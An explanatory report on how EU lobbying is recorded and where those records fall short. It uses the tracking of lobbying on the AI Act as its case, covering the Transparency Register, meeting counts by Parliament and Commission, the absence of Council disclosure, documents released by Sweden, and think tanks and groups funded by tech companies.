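# Gaps in EU lobbying transparency exposed by tracking of the AI Act

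## How the EU records lobbying and how AI Act lobbying was tracked

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that seek to influence EU decisions declare who they are, what they lobby on and what they spend. Officials and Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also publish records of their meetings with lobbyists. Campaigners and journalists have used both sources to work out who lobbied on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI, and how often. These sources miss most contacts with junior Commission staff and with national governments, they often don't show who pays for a trade association or a think tank, and some of what lobbyists enter in the register is wrong. Several of these gaps were wider during the AI Act negotiations than they are now, because the institutions tightened their rules between late 2023 and 2025.

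### The AI Act's path through the institutions

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states negotiate, each amend the draft and then have to agree on a single text. They usually do this in trilogues, which are closed negotiations with the Commission. Lobbyists can lobby any of the three institutions, and each has different disclosure rules.

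The Commission set up an expert group on AI in June 2018, almost three years before it proposed the AI Act, according to the chronology in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023). The report was written for Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a research and campaign group that opposes corporate influence on EU policy. The Commission laid out options for regulation in February 2020, and commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton presented the proposal in April 2021. That November, a first compromise text in the Council added general-purpose AI, models usable for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. MEPs had tabled thousands of amendments by June 2022, and the Council adopted its position in December 2022.

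Parliament agreed its position in June 2023, and trilogues took up the second half of the year. Corporate Europe Observatory published a second report, *Byte by byte* (2023), in November, while the trilogues were still running. Negotiators announced a political deal on 9 December 2023 (Meyer, 2023, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*). The act entered into force in 2024 (Euronews, 2025).

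### The register and the 2021 agreement

Parliament has had a lobby register since 1996, at first mostly to manage lobbyists' access to its buildings. It set up a joint register with the Commission in 2011. The two revised the arrangement in 2014, when the Council became an observer. The Council joined fully under the current agreement (the 2021 agreement), which the three institutions signed on 20 May 2021, about a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The agreement took effect on 1 July, so it was in force for almost all of the legislative negotiation on the AI Act, but the institutions have since changed the rules they use to apply it.

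The agreement's official title refers to a "mandatory" register, which is misleading. Register staff Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, told an audience of lobbyists that registration is voluntary but becomes mandatory for key lobbying activities. The agreement binds only the three institutions and carries no fines. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, pointed out in a 2024 report that the agreement is not an enforceable law.

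Lobbyists join the register because of the registration requirement (officially "conditionality"), under which officials may meet, and events may admit, only registered lobbyists. A company must register before it can meet a commissioner or get a long-term pass to Parliament's buildings. Each institution chooses which activities require registration.

The Commission had wanted more uniform rules, and its 2016 proposal listed the contacts with each institution that would require registration. *The Reform of the EU Transparency Register* (Fyhr, 2021), a legal study by a Finnish diplomat, traces how that list was dropped. Parliament's negotiators defended the independence of an MEP's mandate, which means that nobody may bind a member by instructions. In the Council, the obstacle was the permanent representations, the diplomatic offices in Brussels that negotiate for the member states. Under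 the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, each state controls its own mission, so an EU agreement could not impose rules on these offices. The compromise left each institution to adopt its own decisions.

Margarida Silva of CEO told The Parliament Magazine, in *EU institutions reach agreement on new interinstitutional transparency register*, that the reform mostly introduced "small tweaks" and that the institutions had failed to agree on the point that was supposed to make the register mandatory in practice. Fyhr conceded that a broader compulsory register would have been better, but thought that including the Council's secretariat was a real gain.

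The legal objections apply much less to the institutions' own employees than to MEPs and national diplomats, because each institution is free to instruct its own staff. Without needing a new agreement, the Commission extended the registration requirement in December 2024 from its most senior officials to everyone with management functions, and Parliament adopted a similar rule for its managers in May 2025.

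The register's growth after these extensions gives some idea of how much it used to miss. The auditors found 12,653 registrants in October 2022, in the middle of the AI Act negotiations. Kergueno (2026) reports 17,269 by 27 April 2026, with 4,112 organisations joining in 2025 alone, in *Who really has the EU's ear*, an article for Transparency International EU (TI EU), the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation. Kergueno attributes the increase largely to the new requirements and suspects that the earlier rules had reached only "the tip of the iceberg". Some of the newcomers may have only recently started lobbying the EU. Still, an organisation that dealt only with mid-level officials between 2021 and 2023 had little reason to register, and nobody knows how many such organisations worked on the AI Act.

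### What counts as lobbying

The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, defines lobbying broadly as any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. This includes meetings, conferences, replies to public consultations, communication campaigns, draft amendments, position papers, opinion polls and commissioned research.

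The agreement excludes several activities from the definition. Spontaneous encounters and purely private or social meetings do not count, nor do submissions that answer a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. The exception for requested submissions could matter a lot in a technical field. If an official drafting rules on large AI models asks a developer how it tests them, the answer falls outside the definition, even if the developer's interests shape it. The agreement also exempts lawyers who advise clients on how to comply with existing law and individuals who act strictly for themselves.

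Some bodies are exempt from registering regardless of their activities, including political parties, churches, the public authorities of member states, and foreign governments that act through their own diplomats. Schyns documents that the US government sent the Czech presidency of the Council a paper in September 2022 warning against heavy obligations for all providers of general-purpose AI. The US government did not have to register to do this.

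An activity can count as lobbying without requiring registration. An organisation that only pays for an advertising campaign or a study is lobbying under the agreement, but no institution requires it to register. The term "meeting" is narrower still, and each institution defines it separately. Under the Commission rules that the European Court of Auditors examined for 2019 to 2022, a scheduled video call between a lobbyist and a commissioner counted as a meeting, but a one-to-one phone call or an exchange of emails did not.

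### What registrants declare about money

Since 2021 the financial information in an entry has depended on whose interests the registrant says it represents.

| Whose interests | Typical registrants | Financial declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Its own or its members' | Companies, trade associations | Estimated yearly lobbying costs, in brackets from under €10,000 to €10 million or more, plus the cost of each intermediary it hires |
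| Its clients' (intermediaries) | Lobbying consultancies, law firms | Revenue from each client, in brackets up to €1 million or more, with the EU proposals targeted for that client |
| Non-commercial | NGOs, foundations, universities | Total budget and main types of funding, plus the name and amount of every contribution above both €10,000 and 10% of the budget |

All three groups also declare EU grants that help pay their operating costs.

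One result is that the figures cannot be compared across groups. Before the 2021 agreement, every registrant estimated its lobbying costs. Now an NGO that spends a tenth of its €2 million budget on lobbying declares the full €2 million, while a company declares only its lobbying costs. For this reason, CEO and the German group LobbyControl, which together run the LobbyFacts database, want all registrants to state a yearly lobbying figure again.

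Each declared cost estimate covers a whole year of EU lobbying on all subjects, so it doesn't show how much was spent on a single law. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2023 that the tech sector's lobbying budgets had risen from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million. That total includes lobbying on other subjects, such as competition and online platforms, and the AI Act's share can't be separated out. Intermediaries come closest to providing a figure for one law because they name the proposals they worked on for each client, but a consultancy that worked on three proposals for one client still declares a single cost bracket.

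The rules on funding sources are also lopsided. Non-commercial bodies must name their large contributors, but trade associations list only their members and their own lobbying costs, and do not have to disclose how much each member pays.

### How the data reach the public

Each organisation fills in its own register entry and updates it at least once a year. The register's secretariat, a small office staffed jointly by the three institutions, checks whether a new applicant is eligible before publishing its entry. Officials and MEPs write the records of their meetings with lobbyists. In a 2025 training session for journalists, *Investigating EU lobbying*, Corporate Europe Observatory said that all the data in the register are self-declared except Parliament passes and Commission meetings.

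The Commission began publishing the meetings of its top officials in late 2014, on more than 90 separate web pages (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2024, *Integrity Watch EU at 10*). It moved these records into one open dataset only in 2022, a year into the AI Act negotiations. Parliament still publishes each MEP's meetings on that MEP's own page. Outside groups have built three tools to make this information usable.

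**Integrity Watch EU** is TI EU's website for the institutions' lobbying data. It went online in October 2014 with one dataset, on MEPs' outside incomes. In 2015 it linked Commission meetings to the register for the first time, according to Transparency International's *Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests*, so users could see what kind of organisation had met whom. It now also covers MEPs' meetings, and it added a section on lobbyists in May 2026.

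The link to the register works only for the Commission's meetings. MEPs often enter lobbyists' names in their own wording. TI EU's meetings, for example, are listed under "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe" as well as its official name. Kergueno found that only slightly more than half of MEPs consistently used the name in the register. Software therefore can't reliably sort Parliament's meetings by type of organisation, so someone has to do it by hand.

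Integrity Watch EU takes its data only from the EU institutions' websites. It describes the data as "entirely self-reported", takes no responsibility for their accuracy, and asks users to check findings against those websites. If an official did not record a meeting, whether or not they had a duty to, it is missing from Integrity Watch too. A chart showing few meetings for a department may therefore reflect little lobbying or little reporting.

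LobbyFacts copies the register once a day and combines it with the Commission's meeting records. It is especially useful because it has kept daily copies since February 2012, and much of that history is no longer on the official site. The archive has gaps, and LobbyFacts dates the start of the most important one to 20 September 2021, five months after the AI Act proposal. Searching by subject is also unreliable because registrants describe what they lobby on in their own words, such as "AI Act" or "digital policy".

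**Parltrack** is a volunteer-style project that one person has led since 2011, when it grew out of the campaign against the international anti-counterfeiting treaty ACTA, according to Influence Mapping's *Parltrack*. Its scrapers automatically extract the contents of Parliament's web pages and turn them into data that others can download. Its stated aim, in Parltrack's *Playing with the data locally*, is to "liberate the data from the many horrible ways it is published".

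### Who counted the AI Act meetings

The best-known counts of lobbying on the AI Act came from Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), although people often associate EU lobbying figures with Integrity Watch. CEO used Parltrack's data for Parliament and the Commission's published records for the Commission. Transparency International EU's figures tend to cover a broader range of topics. In one analysis, it counted 492 Commission meetings on digital policy, including meetings on the AI Act and on enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

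For CEO's first count, Parltrack scraped Parliament's site on 16 January 2023 and found 35,287 lobby meetings on all subjects. CEO counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence in any language, or if it mentioned AIDA, Parliament's temporary committee on AI. This gave 1,012 meetings. For the second count, Parltrack scraped the site again on 12 October 2023. The total had grown to 51,846, of which 12,924 were from 2023, and a similar keyword search found 277 AI meetings for that year. CEO also counted 97 meetings on AI in 2023 among those that senior Commission officials had published.

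The keyword method misses AI Act meetings that MEPs logged under descriptions such as "digital policy" or "introductory meeting", and it includes AI meetings that had nothing to do with the bill. The first count starts in 2019, two years before the Act was proposed, so its 1,012 recorded meetings are about AI in general. The second count stops eight weeks before the December deal, so it misses the last and most contested part of the trilogues. CEO used public information to assign each lobbyist to a category such as industry or civil society, and left the category blank where it found none. These labels are a campaign group's judgement, but CEO published the scraped data with both reports, so others can redo the labelling.

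## Meeting records: what the counts showed and whom they left out

Companies and trade associations held most of the AI meetings in each count by Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO). Schyns found that the 1,012 meetings in the first count involved 551 different lobbyists. For 2023, CEO counted MEPs' meetings separately from those of commissioners, their cabinets (private offices) and other senior Commission officials.

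| | MEPs, 2019 to 16 January 2023 | MEPs, 2023 to 12 October | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI meetings | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With companies and trade associations | 565 (56%) | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
| With civil society | 130 (13%) | about 1 in 10 | 12 (12%) |

Most lobbyists in the first count had only one or a few meetings with MEPs. Google had the most, with 28, but the European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14. Two digital rights groups were also in the top ten. Civil society had much less access to commissioners and their cabinets. In 2023, Google alone had ten AI meetings with them, compared with twelve for all civil society organisations together.

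MEPs recorded 67 AI meetings in March 2023, the busiest month of that year, when Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI, a newcomer among the top lobbyists, had four of its seven meetings that month. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament voted on its position in June, and only 52 in the following four months. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, as the trilogues began. Lobbyists seem to have moved on to the Commission once Parliament had settled its text, though the summer recess and late reporting by MEPs may explain some of the drop in MEP meetings.

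### Who did not have to report

Until November 2023, most MEPs could choose whether to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Under the European Parliament's rules of procedure, members "should" publish scheduled meetings, but only committee chairs, rapporteurs (the MEPs who lead Parliament's work on a bill) and shadow rapporteurs (who follow it for the other political groups) had to. In September 2023, Parliament adopted a reform that extended this duty to all MEPs and added meetings with representatives of non-EU governments, according to its *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. Both of CEO's counts predate the change, although the stricter rule covered the last weeks of the AI Act trilogues.

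Some of the MEPs who were required to report their meetings ignored the requirement. Schyns found that several published their meetings only after CEO contacted them for its research. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, the shadow rapporteurs for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, reported none even then. No other member of their group reported a meeting on AI either, which Schyns called "highly doubtful", although they may have had no such meetings to report.

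Parliamentary assistants did not have to report their meetings with lobbyists. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists "realise that it is more productive to meet with the assistant", because assistants and political advisers do the drafting. The assistant also said that a company like Microsoft, with an office a hundred metres from Parliament, builds relationships through regular meetings long before a particular bill arrives.

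Uneven reporting also affects the comparison between industry and civil society. In the first count, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the industry meetings but only 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13% of those with industry. If the groups that met more civil society organisations also published their meetings more diligently, the true industry share was higher than 56%. Reporting habits differed by group after publication became compulsory. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025), a report for TI EU, found that by June 2025 every Green MEP had published meetings, while nearly 40% of the members of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group and of the non-attached MEPs had published none. There is no comparable figure for 2019 to 2023, so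 the size of this bias is unknown.

Late entries are another problem. By CEO's figures, the number of meetings on all subjects listed on Parliament's site grew by 16,559 between the two snapshots, but only 12,924 meetings in the second snapshot had taken place in 2023. Unless the software missed some pages the first time, MEPs must have added at least 3,600 older meetings after January 2023. The count of 1,012 therefore probably left out even some meetings that MEPs eventually reported.

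At the Commission, only commissioners, their cabinets and Directors-General, who head the departments, had to publish their meetings. That was about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*. At DG CNECT, the department that drafted the AI Act, the rule covered Director-General Roberto Viola but not the directors and heads of unit below him, who supervise the staff who write the text. Their meetings during the negotiations therefore did not have to appear in the data that CEO counted.

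### A before-and-after test

In December 2024, the European Commission extended both the registration requirement and the duty to publish meetings to its management staff. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) covers everyone from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit and applies from 1 January 2025. These officials must publish the date, place, participants and subject of each meeting, along with minutes, within two weeks. Kergueno (2025) reports in *New data, more corporate access?* that the change added some 1,100 officials. It also makes it possible to estimate how much the old rules had missed.

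TI EU found 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission's mandate in December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous mandate. If lobbyists had been equally active in both periods, about 38% of the 5,813 meetings would have been recorded under the old rules.

The two Commissions may not have been equally active. The previous one took office in December 2019, so a similar period would have ended a few weeks into the first Covid lockdowns. The lockdowns probably reduced the number of meetings, which would make the old rules look worse than they were. The new Commission also had a different agenda, with more emphasis on simplification and competitiveness. On the other hand, the new duty did not apply in December 2024, so the later figure leaves out most of the extra officials for that month.

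TI EU also counts a meeting once for each organisation that attends, so a head of unit who meets five companies together adds five to the total. The 5,813 figure therefore counts attendances, and there were fewer separate meetings. This doesn't distort the comparison if group meetings were equally common before and after.

Kergueno reported in 2026 that the new Commission had logged 27,523 meetings by 27 April that year, more than in the whole of the 2019–2024 mandate. For Parliament, the table uses TI EU's figures to estimate the share of meetings that would have been visible under the rules before its reform if lobbyists had been as active then as they were afterwards.

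| Comparison | Previous mandate | Current mandate | Share visible under old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, first four months | 2,183 | 5,813 | 38% |
| Commission, monthly average to April 2026 | under 460 | about 1,630 | under 28% |
| Parliament, first year | about 7,200 | over 30,000 | 24% |
| Parliament, monthly average to April 2026 | about 1,070 | about 2,950 | 36% |

The two Parliament figures differ partly because more MEPs began publishing their meetings voluntarily as the last mandate went on, and because the new rule already applied in its final months. In 2023, the year of the trilogues, MEPs published about 1,380 meetings a month, a little under half the later rate. Coverage of the AI Act's rapporteurs was probably better, since they had to report their meetings.

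An older study by ALTER-EU, a coalition of more than 200 public interest groups and trade unions, measured the gap directly. ALTER-EU used access-to-documents requests to obtain data on lobby meetings in the Commission's finance department between January and July 2016, and found that 81% of them were with officials outside the publication rules (ALTER-EU, 2017). In the trade department in 2015, the figure was 83% for lobbying on TTIP, a planned trade agreement with the United States. Neither finding concerns AI, but both avoid the main weakness of the before-and-after test because they compare reported and unreported meetings in the same months. The figures leave out commissioners and their cabinets, who had to publish their meetings, and include staff below management level, who still don't have to. Both differences help explain why ALTER-EU found a lower visible share, 19% and 17%, than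 TI EU's figures suggest.

ALTER-EU also found that 92% of the finance department's unreported meetings were with corporate lobbyists, so for that department at least, including them would not have made the record more balanced.

For the AI Act, these percentages give only a rough idea of scale. If the 97 meetings of senior officials in 2023 were 38% of the total, directors and heads of unit would have held about 160 more. The real number could be smaller, because AI attracted unusual attention at senior levels. Google's chief executive met commissioner Thierry Breton, and Microsoft's president visited the Commission a month later. It could also be larger, because lobbyists who want to change the wording of a technical law have good reason to talk to the officials who draft it.

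### What the Commission's records still leave out

Commission staff without management functions remain outside the rules in 2026. Daniel Freund, a Green MEP who welcomed the extension, argued at the time that the ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists should apply to all staff involved in political matters. Judging by TI EU's figures, contact becomes less frequent further down the hierarchy. The newly covered officials added roughly three meetings each in the first four months, while the 400 or so senior people under the old rules had averaged more than five. But junior officials far outnumber managers, so their meetings could still add up to a large number.

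The rules also exempt several kinds of contact for everyone they cover. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024), which applies to commissioners and their cabinets, has the same exceptions as the decision on management staff. Emails and unplanned phone calls still appear to fall outside the rules, because both decisions define a meeting as an "encounter" organised by one side. Both decisions exempt meetings with member states' authorities, foreign governments and their embassies. A US diplomat who discusses the AI Act with a head of unit leaves no published record, although a scheduled conversation with an MEP on the same subject should now appear in Parliament's data.

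The exception for requested expertise applies to meetings too. The Commission used it for a closed-door roundtable on 6 February 2025 about the first "omnibus", a package that weakened EU laws on companies' sustainability reporting and supply chains. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) reports that TI EU needed 17 months and a formal appeal to obtain the list of participants. Of the 110 organisations listed, at least two-thirds represented business interests, 13 described themselves as NGOs, and 12 were not in the register.

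The roundtable had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how many meetings can go unrecorded when a single event is exempt. It took place during the four months in which TI EU found 5,813 meetings, and under TI EU's method it could have added as many as 110 more. Because the Commission does not have to record such meetings, readers cannot tell from the published data how often it has used the exception for AI.

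The Commission stopped assigning each meeting to a policy area in 2024, as Kergueno noted. This made the published records harder to search, because anyone looking for meetings on AI now has to rely on how officials word the subject line, as TI EU did for its figure of 492 digital policy meetings.

The compulsory minutes must include the main points raised and the positions expressed, but some contain little detail. According to a request for documents filed on the AsktheEU website, *Commissioners' meeting with industry regarding "Omnibus"*, the published notes named only general topics and gave none of the industry's demands or arguments.

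The published records also leave out the names of the people who represented the lobbyists. The two decisions forbid publishing these names because they are personal data, so a reader can see that Google met a director but not whether it sent its chief executive or a junior lobbyist, or whether that person used to work at the Commission. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, has said the Commission should restore the option of asking lobbyists to disclose their names.

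### What Parliament's records still leave out

MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists, and they have to publish only scheduled meetings. Porche found that 88 MEPs had declared no meetings in their first year, and thought it more likely that they had failed to report meetings than that they had met nobody. Penalties can be as mild as a reprimand.

The entries are often of poor quality. "Exchange of views" was among the most common subjects, though it does not identify the topic. Such vague subjects make it hard to count meetings on AI. Names are also recorded inconsistently, so organisations that have not registered are difficult to pick out.

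The European Parliament withdrew Amazon's access badges in February 2024 after the company failed to attend hearings on workers' rights. Amazon's representatives still had 66 recorded meetings with MEPs between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly on digital infrastructure, competitiveness and digital laws such as the AI Act, according to Kroet's *EU Parliament ban doesn’t impact Amazon’s meetings with lawmakers*. MEPs listed 19 of them as held in Parliament. Kroet suggested that consultants might have attended in Amazon's place or that some were really video calls. A Parliament spokesperson said Amazon's staff could still apply for visitor badges. The meeting records don't show which explanation is right.

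Entry logs offer a partial check on what MEPs report. The campaign group Reclaim Finance obtained data on lobbyists' visits to Parliament from August 2025 to July 2026 and compared them with the published meetings. Manickawasagar (2026) reported in *62,684 entries a year* that lobbyists were at times in the building without any clear reason. Some had surely come for hearings or public events, so an unexplained visit does not prove a hidden meeting. Private interests accounted for at least 62% of visits and 67% of meetings with MEPs, so in this case the meeting records did not understate industry's share. The analysis focused on fossil fuel companies, and nobody has published a similar comparison for AI.

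For the Council, which negotiated the other half of the AI Act's text, there is no comparable set of meeting records at all.

### The latest totals

By 27 April 2026, Integrity Watch EU listed 63,518 meetings for the current Parliament, more than twice as many as for the Commission. Kergueno found that 500 organisations accounted for 47% of the Commission meetings and that NGOs took part in only 16%.

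In October 2026 the Financial Times compared the register with both institutions' meeting records since the 2024 election. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reported that the newspaper counted 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any single European company had. Google had 22 meetings on the "digital omnibus", a package that would, among other things, give companies more freedom to train AI models on personal data. The newspaper called its figures estimates because it had found errors and missing information in the records, and it checked part of the material by hand.

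The same analysis found about 29,000 meetings between MEPs and organisations that were not in the register. MEPs broke no rule by holding them. Some may have been with foreign governments, which do not have to register, although MEPs must publish their meetings with them. For the rest, the public cannot use the register to check who funds the organisation or what it spends on lobbying.

*American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) describes an analysis by the Dutch outlet Emerce, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the US companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026. *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (MLex, 2025) reports that CEO and LobbyControl found AI to be the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025. These figures cannot be compared directly with CEO's counts for 2023 to show that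 AI lobbying has grown, because the Commission's later meeting records cover many more people.

Meeting counts also do not show who got their way. When presenting TI EU's data, Kergueno cautioned that "access does not equal legislative impact". In the Financial Times count, the environmental organisations WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410 meetings, well ahead of Google, but environmental groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy. Evidence of influence has to come from other sources, which also need careful handling. Kergueno and colleagues report that ExxonMobil met commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis the day before the omnibus roundtable and later claimed that one of the laws in the package had been "modified because of our advocacy". The claim may be true, but lobbyists have an interest in taking credit for a result they wanted.

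## Released documents: lobbying of governments and groups funded by tech companies

Meeting records show almost nothing about lobbying of the Council on the AI Act, and they list the organisations that attended meetings but not the companies that fund those organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) has tried to fill these gaps with interviews and with documents that public bodies released under freedom-of-information laws.

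### What the Council has to disclose

Staff in the Council's General Secretariat work under weaker lobbying rules than Commission staff. In September 2023, the European Court of Auditors found that lobbyists had to be in the register to meet the Secretary-General or a Director-General, take part in thematic briefings or speak at the secretariat's public events. The rules only encouraged more junior staff to check the register, and nobody in the secretariat had to publish their meetings.

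National diplomats do most of the negotiating, and the only lobbying commitment that covers them is a political declaration from 2021. Each government promised that its ambassador to the EU and the ambassador's deputy would meet only registered lobbyists, and would publish those meetings, during their country's six-month Council presidency and the six months before it. Because the presidency rotates among 27 member states, the commitment covers two people per country for one year in every thirteen and a half.

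The promise covered very few of the people who mattered in the AI Act trilogues. In the second half of 2023, it applied to four diplomats from Spain, which held the presidency, and Belgium, which was next in line. That November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, then the name for general-purpose AI models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The promise did not cover those three countries' diplomats at the time. France's year under the declaration had ended in June 2022. Germany's last presidency ended in December 2020, before the declaration existed, and Italy's was in 2014.

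In September 2023 the auditors counted eight member states with mandatory lobbying registers (Germany, Ireland, Greece, France, Lithuania, Austria, Poland and Slovenia) and four with voluntary ones (Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Romania). Finland, Croatia and the Czech Republic have since introduced mandatory registers. The rules vary considerably. Germany's register, mandatory since January 2022, also covers lobbying of the staff who work for members of parliament, and an intentional violation can cost up to €50,000. In Ireland the maximum penalty is two years in prison. A register of lobbyists does not necessarily record their meetings, and Schyns noted that many member states had no register that would let outsiders easily track whom their officials had met.

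### The papers that Sweden released

The best evidence of how companies lobbied governments on the AI Act comes from Swedish files, although Sweden had neither kind of register in 2023. CEO sent freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government, its permanent representation and the Commission.

The documents behind CEO's first report include minutes of Council meetings. In 2022 the French presidency proposed lighter requirements for general-purpose AI than for high-risk systems. Minutes from that May show that some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted to keep such systems out of the law. Google told the Commission in July that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In the autumn Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that the act needed no specific section on general-purpose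 AI. The Council's position of December 2022 left the Commission to decide which rules should apply after an impact assessment. Schyns called this a win for the tech companies, although it only delayed the rules and did not grant the exemption they had asked for.

Papers from the second half of 2023, which CEO published in full, show what the companies wanted from the trilogues. In early September, Google wrote that the law should focus "only on the most capable foundation models", and only when they were used for high-risk purposes. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts, who would have checked the models. Both companies wanted to narrow the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Microsoft wanted to limit it to "image, audio and video" and Google to "deep fakes", and either wording would have excluded text written by chatbots. Both also asked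 to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome".

Meta sent the member states a 134-page table. Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column document that shows the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and the agreed text. Meta copied this layout and, for dozens of articles and sub-articles, put its own wording in the fourth column with a justification for each change. A government that agreed with Meta could have pasted that wording into its own proposals. CEO argued that only an organisation with several full-time lobbyists could produce such a document, and that rights groups can't match it.

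Meeting records contain none of this detail. Even a complete set would show only that Meta had met a Swedish official to discuss the AI Act.

CEO based its most serious allegation, that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the closed talks, on the date of a released document. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" saying that the act should focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Four days later, on 17 October, the press reported that negotiators were considering a tiered approach, with the strictest duties for "very capable foundation models".

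That may well be right. The paper's title suggests that something had changed, and a company with Microsoft's contacts would probably have heard about it. But singling out the most capable models was not a new idea. Google had used almost the same phrase in its paper from early September, and Parliament's public position from June already treated foundation models differently from other general-purpose systems. The wording is consistent with a leak, but it doesn't prove there was one or indicate who might have leaked.

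The Swedish files reveal little about how much lobbying took place, because they contain only what companies put in writing and sent to Sweden, often as part of a mailing to all member states. If Mistral AI, the French start-up, made its case to the French government, any record would be in Paris. Mistral had good access there. Its co-founding adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies attacked the planned rules. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) that tech companies turned to the Commission and the member states once Parliament had made clear that it would regulate foundation models. Meeting counts support this claim for the Commission. For the member states, the only evidence is the released documents, which prove that lobbying took place but not that it increased.

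Showing that a paper changed a government's vote is harder still. France had its own reason to oppose strict rules, since it hoped to build a national AI industry around companies like Mistral. Companies also lost on some points. Google and Microsoft asked to remove the copyright disclosure, but the final act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

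### The sovereignty defence

An anonymous EU official told Schyns that EU rules cannot govern national delegates' contacts with lobbyists, because these are "a 100% responsibility of each member state" and central to its sovereignty. The French and Czech permanent representations, which chaired the Council talks in 2022, did not respond to Schyns.

The official is largely right about what the EU can impose, and the same obstacle shaped the 2021 agreement. But that answer doesn't explain why governments choose not to publish. They already promise to do so around their presidencies, so they evidently don't see a voluntary commitment as a threat to their sovereignty, and Sweden released lobbyists' papers under its own law. The official's argument also doesn't apply to the General Secretariat, whose staff work for the Council, not for any member state.

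Some evidence of these contacts appears in other institutions' files. Minutes of an October 2021 meeting between Facebook and the private office of commissioner Thierry Breton record that the company was in touch with member states and MEPs about the AI Act. Freedom-of-information requests do not cover MEPs' own notes of their meetings, so Parliament offers no similar source.

### Groups with tech sponsors

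In September 2022 BSA (The Software Alliance), a trade association Microsoft created in 1988, promoted a letter urging the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that big tech companies had asked some small firms in his network to sign it. His alliance advised them not to, because if the makers of general-purpose models were exempt, small firms building products on those models would have to do the compliance work. BSA replied that the rules would discourage AI development in the EU and harm developers and users "large and small".

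Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, did sign the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The network said that sponsors have no voting rights, that it forms all its positions in consultation with its member associations, and that many European start-ups would also fall under the rules. The last point has some merit, because a start-up that trains its own general-purpose model has the same interest in an exemption as Google. The network's position therefore matches the interests of both its sponsors and some of its members, and we can't tell from its signature which counted for more. Allied for Startups also rejected CEO's claims in a later dispute about digital rules. Its response was published with the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

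SME Connect is a network that brings small businesses together with politicians. Three MEPs, Christel Schaldemose, René Repasi and Paul Tang, named it and Allied for Startups in a formal complaint to Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of influencing policymakers. The complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, and Parliament had announced no follow-up by February 2023. Axel Voss, a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, defended SME Connect as a forum that takes no positions and sends MEPs no written input. He added that its tech companies belong to a "Friends of SMEs" network listed in its register entry. A forum that takes no positions can still be useful to a sponsor if it brings the sponsor together with lawmakers in the name of small business.

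Allied for Startups acknowledged its sponsors, and according to Voss, SME Connect's were listed in the register. But when an MEP meets Allied for Startups, the meeting record names only that group, so readers have to know to look up who funds it. Even then, they won't find how much each member contributes, because trade associations don't have to declare it.

### Think tanks and the Commission's experts

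Funding links can also distort the meeting counts. CEO put 127 of the first 1,012 AI meetings it counted in a category for academics, think tanks and research institutes, separate from industry. Some think tanks in Brussels take money from tech companies, so the industry share of 56% excludes any meetings in which those think tanks spoke for their funders' interests.

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is the best-documented case. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all corporate members in 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, so the five companies together would pay at most €150,000. In return, they get access to task forces on EU policy and "input on CEPS research priorities". CEPS led the study that supported the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act,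 so it contributed to the law before any MEP or government saw a draft.

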